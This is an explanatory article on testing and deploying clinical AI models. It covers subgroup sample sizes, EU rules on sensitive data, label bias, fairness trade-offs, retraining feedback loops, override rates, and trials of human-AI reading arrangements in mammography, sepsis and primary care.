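The results also depend on what counts as one prediction. The software calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and in the table, a case counts as detected if any score before sepsis began crossed the threshold. When the researchers instead judged each score by whether sepsis began within the next 12 hours, they found that staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case.

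By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, according to Epic. More than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first.

### How many patients each group needs

In the 2026 validation, Wong and colleagues also compared AUCs by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found no major differences except those associated with how common sepsis was in each group. However, the Michigan data included only 32 Asian patients with sepsis, too few to measure sensitivity well.

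The number of people with the disease needed to estimate a sensitivity is approximately:

*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the expected sensitivity, *d* is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for a 95% confidence interval. For a sensitivity of 90% and a margin of 5 percentage points, *n* is 3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0025, or about 138.

Only people who have the disease count towards the 138. At a prevalence of 1%, the hospital must screen about 13,800 members of the group to find that many. If the group makes up 5% of its patients, it must screen about 276,000 people in total. Comparing two groups requires more people with the disease in each, because both estimates are uncertain. Measuring the difference between two sensitivities of about 90% to within 5 points requires about 277 per group.

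With 32 cases, a measured sensitivity of 60% has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 43% to 77%. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take 369 cases. Michigan recorded its 32 in four months, so at that rate it would need nearly four years. Pooling all four health systems gives 198 Asian patients with sepsis and a margin of about 7 points.

To use the formula, the hospital also has to guess the sensitivity it wants to measure. If the sensitivity turns out to be 80% instead of 90%, the hospital needs 246 cases instead of 138. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) proposes drawing many plausible values from earlier studies of the model instead of relying on one guess.

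A small hospital may never get enough cases. It should then report the whole range, because "no significant difference between groups" may only mean that the test was too small to detect one.

### Sensitive data and the 2026 EU amendment

A hospital can't compare ethnic groups if it doesn't know its patients' ethnicity. EU data protection law puts special restrictions on ethnic origin, health, religion, sexual orientation and several other kinds of data, but not on age or sex. The AI Act of 2024 let developers of high-risk systems use such restricted data in exceptional cases to look for bias, but it gave no such permission to the hospitals and agencies that deploy the systems.

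The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extended the permission to deployers, and to developers of systems outside the high-risk category. Its preamble explains that deployers' actions can cause bias, and that these systems can also be biased, such as those that assess applications for public permits. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

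The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 4a* allows the use of sensitive data only if it is strictly necessary and meets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical measures limit reuse and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
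- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

The EU's data protection authorities had pressed for similar limits. National Law Review reports that their joint opinion in January 2026 asked for a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards.

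Two of the conditions complicate this kind of testing. Small hospitals need to pool their cases but are not allowed to pass the sensitive data to one another. Wong and colleagues' study in the US suggests a solution, since each health system analysed its own patients and shared only the results. The duty to delete the data is harder to reconcile with repeated monitoring, because a bias that the hospital has corrected can return after a software update.

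The amendment gives deployers a permission, not a duty, so a hospital that never checks for bias does not breach this article. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, also stresses that the amendment creates no obligation to look for bias.

### Biased labels in the test

Even a large test with complete data on ethnicity can pass a biased model if the labels contain the same bias. Suppose that groups A and B each have 100 sick people, but doctors diagnosed 90 of them in group A and only 60 in group B. They tended to overlook patients with unusual symptoms, and the model has learned to treat such patients as healthy. It flags nine in ten of the diagnosed patients and one in ten of the undiagnosed ones:

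| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people | 100 | 100 |
| Recorded as sick | 90 | 60 |
| Recorded cases flagged | 81 | 54 |
| Unrecorded cases flagged | 1 | 4 |
| Sensitivity according to the records | 90% | 90% |
| True sensitivity | 82% | 58% |

According to the records, the model has the same sensitivity in both groups, but it actually misses 42 sick people in group B and 18 in group A. The test also counts the model's five correct flags on undiagnosed patients as false alarms.

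The sepsis studies have a similar problem. In the 2026 validation, a patient counted as having sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. If doctors missed the sepsis and never treated it, the patient was recorded as not having it.

A hospital can check for this by having experts review a random sample of cases without seeing the model output or the original diagnosis. The sample must include patients the model cleared, since it may have missed some of them. If the records don't contain enough information for the review, the patients need a new test.

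### Why fairness measures conflict

Even with accurate labels, the hospital may be unable to make the model equally good for both groups on every measure. Suppose the model's sensitivity and specificity are 90% in both groups, but 10% of group A and 20% of group B have the disease. Its positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, is then 50% in group A and 69% in group B.

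Rearranging that formula gives the false positive rate, the share of healthy people whom the model flags:

false positive rate = sensitivity × [prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV]

Suppose the hospital wants a flag to be right 50% of the time in both groups, which is a positive predictive value (PPV) of 50%, and keeps the sensitivity at 90%. The false positive rate then has to be 10% in group A and 22.5% in group B, so healthy people in group B are more than twice as likely to get a false alarm. The groups can have the same PPV, sensitivity and false positive rate only if the disease is equally common in both or the model gives no false alarms.

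The same thing happens with probabilities. Let *a* be the average score of sick people, *b* the average score of healthy people and *p* the prevalence. If the model is calibrated, the average score in the whole group must equal the prevalence:

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* = *p*

This rearranges to *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) = *b* ÷ (1 − *a*). If *a* and *b* are the same in both groups, *p* must be the same too. The only exception is a perfect model, which gives every sick person a score of 1 and every healthy person a score of 0. Extra training can't remove this constraint, so somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters more.

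The argument for calibration is that a score of 30% should mean the same risk for everyone, so that people with equal risk get equal treatment. The argument for equal error rates is that a sick person's chance of being detected, or a healthy person's chance of a false alarm, should not depend on their group. If a flag leads only to a harmless second test, unequal sensitivity is probably the greater concern. If it stops someone's benefits, equal false positive rates matter more, because honest claimants lose their benefits when they are wrongly flagged.

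Before making that choice, the hospital should check that the difference in prevalence is real and not the result of underdiagnosis in one group.

The threshold then depends on how bad each error is. With calibrated probabilities, the total expected harm is lowest if the model flags everyone whose risk is above:

threshold = harm of a false alarm ÷ (harm of a false alarm + harm of a miss)

If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. Staff also need time to follow up the patients the model flags. A hospital that can't follow up 50 a day will have to raise the threshold and accept more misses, or hire more people.

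### Accepted outputs become new labels

Once the model is in use, the hospital repeats the comparison by group at regular intervals and after every update. Performance can decline even if nobody changes the software. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study that followed four models for two and a half years, using 1.83 million records. All four gradually got worse as the patients changed, most noticeably after one year.

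Retraining on recent records can repeat the model's errors, because the model has influenced those records. When a radiologist accepts a false mark on an X-ray, the report records a disease that isn't there, and software may later turn that report into a training label. Similarly, when a caseworker accepts a wrong fraud flag, the claimant's file records fraud.

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this with about 31,000 intensive care stays, roughly 10% of which ended in death. They imagined a model that wrongly predicts that a patient will die. Doctors who trust it switch the patient to palliative care, the patient dies, and the prediction appears correct.

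Of 1,000 such patients, 100 would die anyway and 900 would survive. With a false positive rate of 20%, the model wrongly predicts death for 180 of the survivors. If doctors accept every prediction and all 180 die, the next training set contains 280 deaths instead of 100, most of them caused by the model.

The simulation recorded each false positive in the new data as a death, with a probability that represented the doctors' trust. Adam and colleagues retrained the model, reset the threshold to target a 20% false positive rate, and tested the result on the original labels. With full trust, the false positive rate rose with every update. In one experiment the AUC stayed about the same, because the model still ranked patients in roughly the right order even as it flagged more and more of them.

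The usual advice about updating also no longer held with the feedback loop. With clean labels, a model retrained every year did much better than one trained on data up to 1997 and never changed, but with the loop the retrained model did worse. Refitting on only the latest year of data, which earlier research had recommended, was among the worst options.

Doctors who followed the model only some of the time slowed the damage. The most effective fix was to retrain the model without any of the patients it had flagged. This worked nearly as well as removing only the wrong labels, which a real hospital could not identify.

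Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, extended the work to data on income and credit risk. Complex models deteriorated more than simpler ones because they were better at learning the false labels. A low initial false positive rate also reduced the deterioration. On the credit data, none of the methods they tried for finding the corrupted labels did better than chance. They also point out that a model can appear stable or even improved when tested on the labels it has corrupted, and that a silent trial can't reveal the problem because nobody acts on the outputs.

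These simulations describe a worst case. Few wrong predictions of death cause a death, and doctors don't accept all of them. The danger is more realistic when accepting the output is enough to create the label, as with the X-ray report and the fraud file.

### When treatment changes the outcome

A correct prediction can also distort the records if it leads to treatment that prevents the predicted outcome. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 60 of whom would deteriorate without help, and prompt treatment saves 40 of them. The records show 20 deteriorations, so the positive predictive value appears to be 20%, when it would have been 60% without treatment. A model retrained on these records learns to rate such patients as lower risk. If it stops flagging them, they may no longer get the treatment that reduced their risk. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley,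 Emerson and colleagues, 2021) links the resulting miscalibration to replacing a score that already guides treatment.

Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, estimated how much retraining would reduce the performance of CHARTwatch, a model that has warned of deteriorating patients at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since 2020. They surveyed clinicians and reviewed patient charts after 100 consecutive alerts, then simulated retraining under the assumption that alerts prevented 10%, 30% or 50% of bad outcomes. The 10% scenario was closest to what they had observed. Each retraining lowered AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up over time. Leaving flagged patients who had not deteriorated out of the retraining data may reduce these losses.

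A model can also appear accurate because decisions based on it harm patients in the way it predicted. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that wants to reduce radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer and decides to treat only those a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these are the patients who benefited most from it.

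With invented numbers, suppose there are equally many patients with slow and fast tumours, and that radiotherapy helps only the second group:

| | Everyone treated | Model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Six-month survival, fast tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Overall survival | 50% | 40% |
| Model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

More patients die, and the model's AUC rises because the patients it expected to die sooner now do so even more often.

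Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved a general version of this result for a simple setting, in which doctors used to treat everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups. If the treatment never does harm and goes only to those with the better prognosis, the AUC can't fall, even when more patients die under the new policy. If doctors instead start treating high-risk patients whom nobody treated before, a successful treatment lowers the AUC. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might therefore keep a harmful model or withdraw a helpful one.

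Calibration has a similar problem. If a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, the same predictions match the old outcomes and the new ones, so the outcomes can't have changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for deciding on treatment, because it either changed no decisions or changed them only where treatment made no difference.

They suggest that a low AUC like the one in the 2021 study of Epic's model could partly reflect patients who benefited, but they did not test this. To find out, a hospital would ideally give a randomly chosen group of clinicians access to the model and compare their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after the launch is easier but less reliable, because other things change at the same time.

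Between such trials, patients who don't get the treatment are useful for monitoring the model, because their outcomes still show the risk without treatment. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) simulated doctors who treated nearly everyone above a predicted risk of 50% and nearly nobody below it. In one scenario, monitoring took much longer to detect that the model had become less accurate when doctors relied on it this heavily than when they relied on it less. In another, the degree of reliance made little difference.

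### What override rates reveal and hide

Hospitals can count overrides without waiting for patient outcomes, so the override rate is a useful early warning. If doctors on one ward reject twice as many flags after a software update, something has probably changed in the model, the patients or the staff. A higher rate for one ethnic group could mean that the model works less well for that group, or that doctors trust it less for those patients. Someone needs to look at the cases to find out which.

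A high dismissal rate can also be correct. At Michigan's threshold for the sepsis model, 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis. A manager who saw staff dismiss 87% of the flags might wrongly think they were ignoring the software, but staff who dismissed only 50% would be acting on many false alarms.

Two doctors with the same override rate can perform very differently. Suppose the model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and both doctors override it 100 times. One corrects all 100 errors and is right in every case. The other rejects 100 correct outputs, accepts all the errors and is right in only 800 cases, which is worse than the model alone. Comparing their decisions with patient outcomes would show the difference, but a doctor who dismisses a flag may not order the test needed to check it.

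Agreement with an alert is just as ambiguous. In the CHARTwatch survey by Colacci and colleagues, clinicians disagreed with 34 of the 100 alerts, agreed with 30 and had expected the other 36. An override rate would at best identify the 34 disagreements. The other 66 alerts would look like cases in which the model had guided the doctor, though it may have added nothing in the 36 that clinicians had expected. Missed cases are even harder to see, because software that raises no alert usually gives the doctor nothing to accept or reject.

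In a 2022 paper, Adam and colleagues recommend asking for the clinician's opinion before the output appears and again immediately afterwards. This distinguishes doctors who changed their answer from "no sepsis" to "sepsis" because of the alert from those who had already said "sepsis". Asking twice about every patient would take too much time, so Adam and colleagues suggest doing it for a small random sample.

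## Choosing which cases a person judges and who reads first

A hospital that has tested a model and set a threshold still has to decide which cases a doctor will judge, and whether the doctor sees the model's output before or after forming an opinion. The same software can replace one of two readers, assist a single reader or select which images a person reads. Each arrangement gives doctors different opportunities to correct the model's errors or override its correct answers.

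### Ways to divide the work

| Arrangement | What the model does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader | Reads every case separately | Reads every case, and helps settle disagreements |
| Side by side | Shows its output next to the case | Reads every case with the output in view |
| Sorting | Scores every case first | Spends more time on high-scoring cases |
| Alerts | Checks the record in the background | Decides, and reconsiders if an alert appears |
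| Model alone for some cases | Closes the low-risk cases | Judges the rest |

A trial at 30 screening sites in England is testing whether software can replace the second of the two people who now read each mammogram (Yesil, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, 2026). The £10 million programme will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

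A narrower version uses the model only to recheck cases that radiologists have cleared. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a French study in which a model reread mammograms already classified as normal or benign. This can catch missed cancers, but it can't prevent unnecessary recalls, because the model doesn't reread the mammograms of women whom radiologists have already decided to recall.

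In side-by-side reading, the radiologist remains the only human reader and sees what the model found. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, while a hospital system introduced an FDA-approved tool. The radiologists agreed with 84% of the tool's flags and 97% of its negative results. They rejected 30% of the flags at first and 12% by the second year.

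The radiologists may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have started checking it less carefully. Agreement rates can't distinguish the two. Patient deaths did not change, although each radiologist's monthly scans nearly doubled. Some radiologists rejected half of the flags and others almost none, so the same flag could lead to a different diagnosis depending on who was working.

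*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises some evidence on the order of reading, from an analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 studies of clinicians working with AI. Teams did better when clinicians considered the output alongside their own assessment than when the clinician and the AI worked on the case in turn. Teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the model alone less often than the researchers had expected.

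Such averages can miss a drawback of side-by-side reading. A doctor who has already seen the output can no longer give an independent opinion, and the benefit of a second opinion depends on how independent it is.

### When a reviewer improves on the model

Suppose a doctor answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and a model answers it correctly 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, 1,000 cases divide like this:

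| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 720 | 80 |
| Doctor wrong | 180 | 20 |

The doctor and the model disagree in 260 cases, or 26%. When they agree, the doctor has no particular reason to reconsider, so the model's effect on the final judgements depends on what the doctor does in the 260 cases where they disagree.

The model alone gets 900 cases right. The doctor starts with the 720 that both got right, so to beat the model, the doctor must pick the right side in more than 180 of the 260 disagreements, or 69%. Always deferring to the model only matches its total of 900. Always keeping the first answer is right in 31% of disagreements and gives a total of 800, while tossing a coin gives 850 on average. A doctor who picked the right side every time would get 980 cases right, 80 more than the model.

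In general, the doctor must pick the right side in more than this share of disagreements:

required share = (model's accuracy − share both get right) ÷ share of cases in which they disagree

The requirement rises as the model improves. If the doctor stays at 80% and the model reaches 95%, the doctor has to be right in more than 83% of disagreements. If a hospital installs a better model and leaves the review unchanged, a review that used to help may start to do harm.

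Errors are rarely independent in practice. A blurred image is hard for everyone, and a model trained on doctors' diagnoses can learn their mistakes. The next table keeps the doctor at 80% and the model at 90%, but increases the number of cases that both get wrong:

| Both wrong, per 1,000 | Disagreements | Right picks needed to beat the model | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (independent) | 260 | More than 69% | 98% |
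| 50 | 200 | More than 75% | 95% |
| 80 | 140 | More than 86% | 92% |
| 100 | 100 | Impossible | 90% |

In the last row, the doctor makes every error the model makes, so whenever they disagree, the model is right and the override does harm. The doctor and the model agree in 90% of cases, but those cases include all 100 of the model's errors, so the agreement rate might wrongly reassure a manager.

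This calculation suggests that a hospital should measure how often the final judgement is right when doctor and model disagree. It can do this by finding the true answers for the sample of cases in which it asks doctors for an opinion before showing them the output. If the share of correct judgements is below the required share, the hospital would get more correct answers by changing the arrangement than by telling doctors to be careful.

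### Counting the same evidence twice

Shared information causes another problem when the doctor treats the model's output as new evidence. Suppose 10% of patients with certain symptoms have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. A blood test result multiplies the odds by 6, which raises the probability to 40%. The model's output, based on the same blood test, is also 40%. The doctor should stay at 40%, because the output adds no new information. But a doctor who counts it as separate evidence multiplies the odds by 6 again and arrives at 80%.

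Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this correlation neglect and built a mathematical model of its effects. They define the value of information, *v*, as how much it could reduce the expected loss from wrong decisions if someone used it perfectly. With *H* for what the human knows and *A* for the AI's output, the output is worth

*v*(*A* | *H*) = *v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*H*)

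to that person. An accurate model that only repeats what the doctor knows is worth almost nothing here, while a weaker model with different information may be worth a lot. From this value, Amin and colleagues subtract a penalty for the mistakes people make in combining the output with their own knowledge. If the penalty is larger than the value, showing the output makes decisions worse.

They distinguish four possible results. In augmentation, a person does better with the model than alone, and in impairment, the person does worse. In complementarity, the person and the model together do better than either alone. In automation, the model alone does best.

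Which result occurs depends on how much of the model's information the person already has:

- **Little overlap:** The person benefits even from a weak model. As the model gets better, complementarity gives way to automation.
- **Moderate overlap:** A weak model makes the person worse because of double-counting, so the hospital should hide its output. A stronger model helps, and a very strong one does best alone.
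- **High overlap:** Assistance is never the best choice. The person should decide alone until the model is good enough to replace them.

In all three cases a good enough model eventually wins, assuming people keep double-counting evidence. A doctor who learned which evidence the model had used could avoid doing so. Amin and colleagues' work is theoretical, so a hospital can't use it to estimate how much overlap there is in its own clinic. But it does explain why showing that a model is accurate doesn't settle whether doctors should see its output.

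A hospital could also let software decide who judges each case. DeepMind's *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* describes CoDoC, which learns when a predictive model is likely to be more accurate and when to defer to a clinician. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) tested a choice among three ways to judge chest findings: the model alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the model's output. The score for each case was 1 minus the gap between the stated probability and the correct answer.

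When the experiment put no penalty on using radiologists' time, choosing case by case improved the average score by 0.025 over using the best single arrangement for every case. As the penalty rose, the case-by-case method eventually sent every case to the model. That gain may not justify a complicated system in a small clinic, but it could matter in a programme that handles a million images a year.

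### What 106 experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The pooled differences are in standard deviations, where about 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

People with AI did much better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people were more accurate than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate.

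Two tasks from one of the experiments show the contrast:

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The hotel task is a yes-or-no question, so the earlier calculation applies. If errors were independent, people would have disagreed with the AI in about 48% of cases, and they would have needed to choose the right answer in 69% of those disagreements to match the AI's accuracy. They scored 69% across all cases, which implies that they chose correctly in about 60% of the disagreements.

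Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. A doctor who is more accurate than the model also starts from a better position. If the doctor is right 90% of the time and the model 80%, the doctor's first answer is right in 69% of their disagreements, so keeping it every time matches the better of the two. Any ability to notice their own mistakes then makes the final decisions more accurate than either alone. If the accuracies are reversed, the doctor's first answer is right in only 31% of disagreements, and the doctor has to give up most of those answers just to match the model.

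The experiments are a limited guide to hospitals. Some tested doctors, but others tested students or people doing paid tasks online, and the AI systems date from before mid-2023. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person received the AI's answer and made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. They showed a gain of 0.22, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

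Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that these experiments gave people little chance to learn to tell when the AI was wrong. They reanalysed the 74 papers behind the 106 experiments. In a typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in a single session, without practice and without ever being told the correct answers. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with this feedback.

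With feedback, the person and the AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.12, but without it they fell short by 0.17. When the AI explained its answers, the gain with feedback was larger, at 0.30, and so was the loss without it, at 0.31. An explanation can help someone spot an unreliable answer, but only if they have been able to learn which explanations go with wrong answers.

The evidence that feedback helps is tentative. Both estimates with feedback are compatible with no gain, and none of the experiments varied feedback alone. The finding still points to a difficulty in screening, where a radiologist who clears a mammogram may not learn for two years, if ever, that the woman had cancer.

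### MASAI and the decision to use one reader

The MASAI trial in Sweden is the strongest test of sorting. A second radiologist read only the examinations with the top score of 10. If 90% of examinations get one reading and 10% get two, the average is 1.1 readings instead of 2, or 45% fewer. Lund University reports an actual reduction of 44%.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022, and followed them for two years. Gommers and colleagues give the rates in the final analysis, and The Telegraph India's *AI-supported mammography more effective than standard screening* gives the counts behind them:

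| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers were the main outcome, because they would have risen if single reading had missed a larger number of dangerous cancers. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that the new arrangement was not much worse than the old one. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate up to 20% more interval cancers. The rate with AI was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore met its target, but did not prove that AI reduces interval cancers.

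Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers afterwards, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years otherwise. Some may have become dangerous later, so finding them early could save lives, but others might never have harmed the woman. Detecting either kind raises sensitivity. Encouragingly, sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. There were also fewer large or aggressive interval cancers with AI, though Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive.

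MASAI tested software that both sorted the examinations and marked suspicious areas for the radiologist, so it can't show how much each function contributed. It also can't show that a different clinic would get the same result from the same rule. Kalyan Sivasailam, founder and chief executive of the Indian radiology AI firm 5C Network, warns in The Telegraph India that India has no national screening programme and that its equipment varies widely, so an AI system would need validation on the machines in use there.

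### Images that no radiologist reads

In MASAI, a radiologist looked at every mammogram, but a Spanish trial let the software close low-risk examinations by itself. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the trial included 31,301 women and reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6%. Cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 examinations.

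Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that cancer detection and recalls both rose by about 15%, while the positive predictive value stayed the same. With the software, radiologists had about a third of the examinations left to read.

When a rule closes cases without a human reading, radiologists can still reject false alarms, because they see every examination the model flags as suspicious. But if the model misses a cancer, nobody looks at the image until the woman develops symptoms or returns for her next screening. The hospital can limit this risk by lowering the threshold for sending an examination to a radiologist and by having radiologists read a random sample of the closed examinations.

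Yao and Chae describe a Norwegian study that estimated the trade-off from 30,724 past examinations. Sending radiologists only the scans that the model rated as high risk could have cut human reading by about 70%, but would have missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found, delaying those women's diagnoses. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on what the radiologists would do with the time they saved. Because the estimate is retrospective, it can't show how radiologists would behave if every image they saw came with a high-risk rating.

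The same approach could work outside medicine if an agency automates only the decisions that favour the person affected. A benefits office could let a model approve routine claims and send every proposed refusal to a caseworker. The model's unreviewed errors would cost the office money, but would not stop an honest claimant's payments.

### Alerts during a consultation in Kenya

Most patients at Penda Health's clinics in and around Nairobi see a clinical officer, who has a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree. In 2025 Penda introduced AI Consult, which sends the clinical officer's notes to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, as the officer fills in the record. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one comes with advice. The officer must read a red alert before continuing but can reject its advice.

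The clinical officer therefore usually forms a view before getting the model's feedback on it. This keeps the officer's reasoning more independent than it would be if the model's suggestion came first. But the feedback is based only on what the officer wrote down, so it can't take into account a rash that nobody recorded.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in that group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the group without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Penda and OpenAI staff wrote the study, and Penda actively encouraged clinicians to use the tool.

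A later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, tested the tool without any extra incentive to follow it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly gave 52 of 103 clinical officers access to AI Consult. Experts judged the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit.

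In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that experts judged the diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. But these ratings depend on the notes, so a tool that prompts people to write fuller notes may raise the ratings without improving care as much. There was no significant difference in antibiotic prescribing for fever, new diagnoses of high blood pressure or treatment of malnutrition.

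One reason for the weak effect may be that clinical officers often did not follow the advice. Experts rated the advice safe and appropriate in 92% of the 1,000 red alerts they examined. Clinical officers followed it fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the response justified in only 28.4% of cases. This looks like a lot of under-reliance, although a clinical officer may have had reasons that were not recorded in the notes, such as a patient who could not pay for a test.

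The trial could also have missed an improvement. Whatever the clinician does, few patients in primary care get worse, Penda's care was already good, and 14 days is a short time. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest effect on rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. The tool cost about $0.04 per patient, and spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower with it, so a clinic might reasonably keep it even if the health benefit is small.

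This trial is valuable despite its unclear result because most studies of human-AI teams don't measure what happens to patients. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that most reported benefits from these teams but usually measured performance on a short task instead.

### Models that do better alone

The Kenyan trial kept the clinician in charge of every decision. Some doctors now argue that this will soon make care worse. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) lists three experiments that measured doctors, doctors with a model, and the model alone:

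| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, 6 written cases | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Choosing what to do next, 5 written cases | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Correct diagnosis among ten suggestions, 302 published cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

In the diagnostic experiments, doctors did better with the model than without it, but the improvement closed less than half of the gap between unaided doctors and the model alone. In the experiment on choosing what to do next, doctors using the model did as well as the model alone.

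Several comparisons published in 2026 tested a model against unassisted doctors but didn't test doctors using the model. OpenAI's o1 gave an exact or nearly exact diagnosis in 67.1% of 76 real emergency cases at triage, compared with 55.3% for doctors. A version of Google's Gemini 1.5 produced appropriate plans for 95% of first visits in a simulation with actors, compared with 72% for primary care doctors. Models have improved a great deal since these systems came out, so current ones would probably do better.

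These results also come from conditions that favour a model. Most cases were written summaries or simulations, in which someone had already gathered and organised the relevant facts. In the consultations with actors, doctors had to type into a chat window, which is not how they usually work. The emergency comparison used real cases, but only as text, with no images or examination of the patient.

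Average accuracy can also hide dangerous errors. The same supplement describes NOHARM, which tested 31 language models on 100 real requests for specialist advice. Their recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and 10 of them could kill the patient. A reviewer who catches 8 of those 10 but adds 20 trivial errors raises the total to 112. The model alone is more accurate, but most patients would prefer to have the reviewer check its output.

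### Who should have the final say

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026, argues against giving a human the final judgement. Its opening, which Khosla Ventures has also published, argues that AI alone will probably provide better care than doctors, with or without AI, in five tasks: taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. The essay predicts that a human who is there to correct the AI's errors will add more errors than they remove.

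They rely partly on Vaccaro and colleagues' finding that when AI outperforms people, the two together do worse than the AI alone. This supports their argument for the reviewers studied so far, but it is weaker as a prediction because most participants had no training or feedback and the experiments hardly explored other ways of dividing the work. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) notes that the essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. It also reports that two of the essay's four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care.

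The AMA disagrees. Its chief executive, John Whyte, said in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to be in the loop for now, and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department. Many people would not, but their reluctance is not evidence that keeping physicians in the loop would save more lives.

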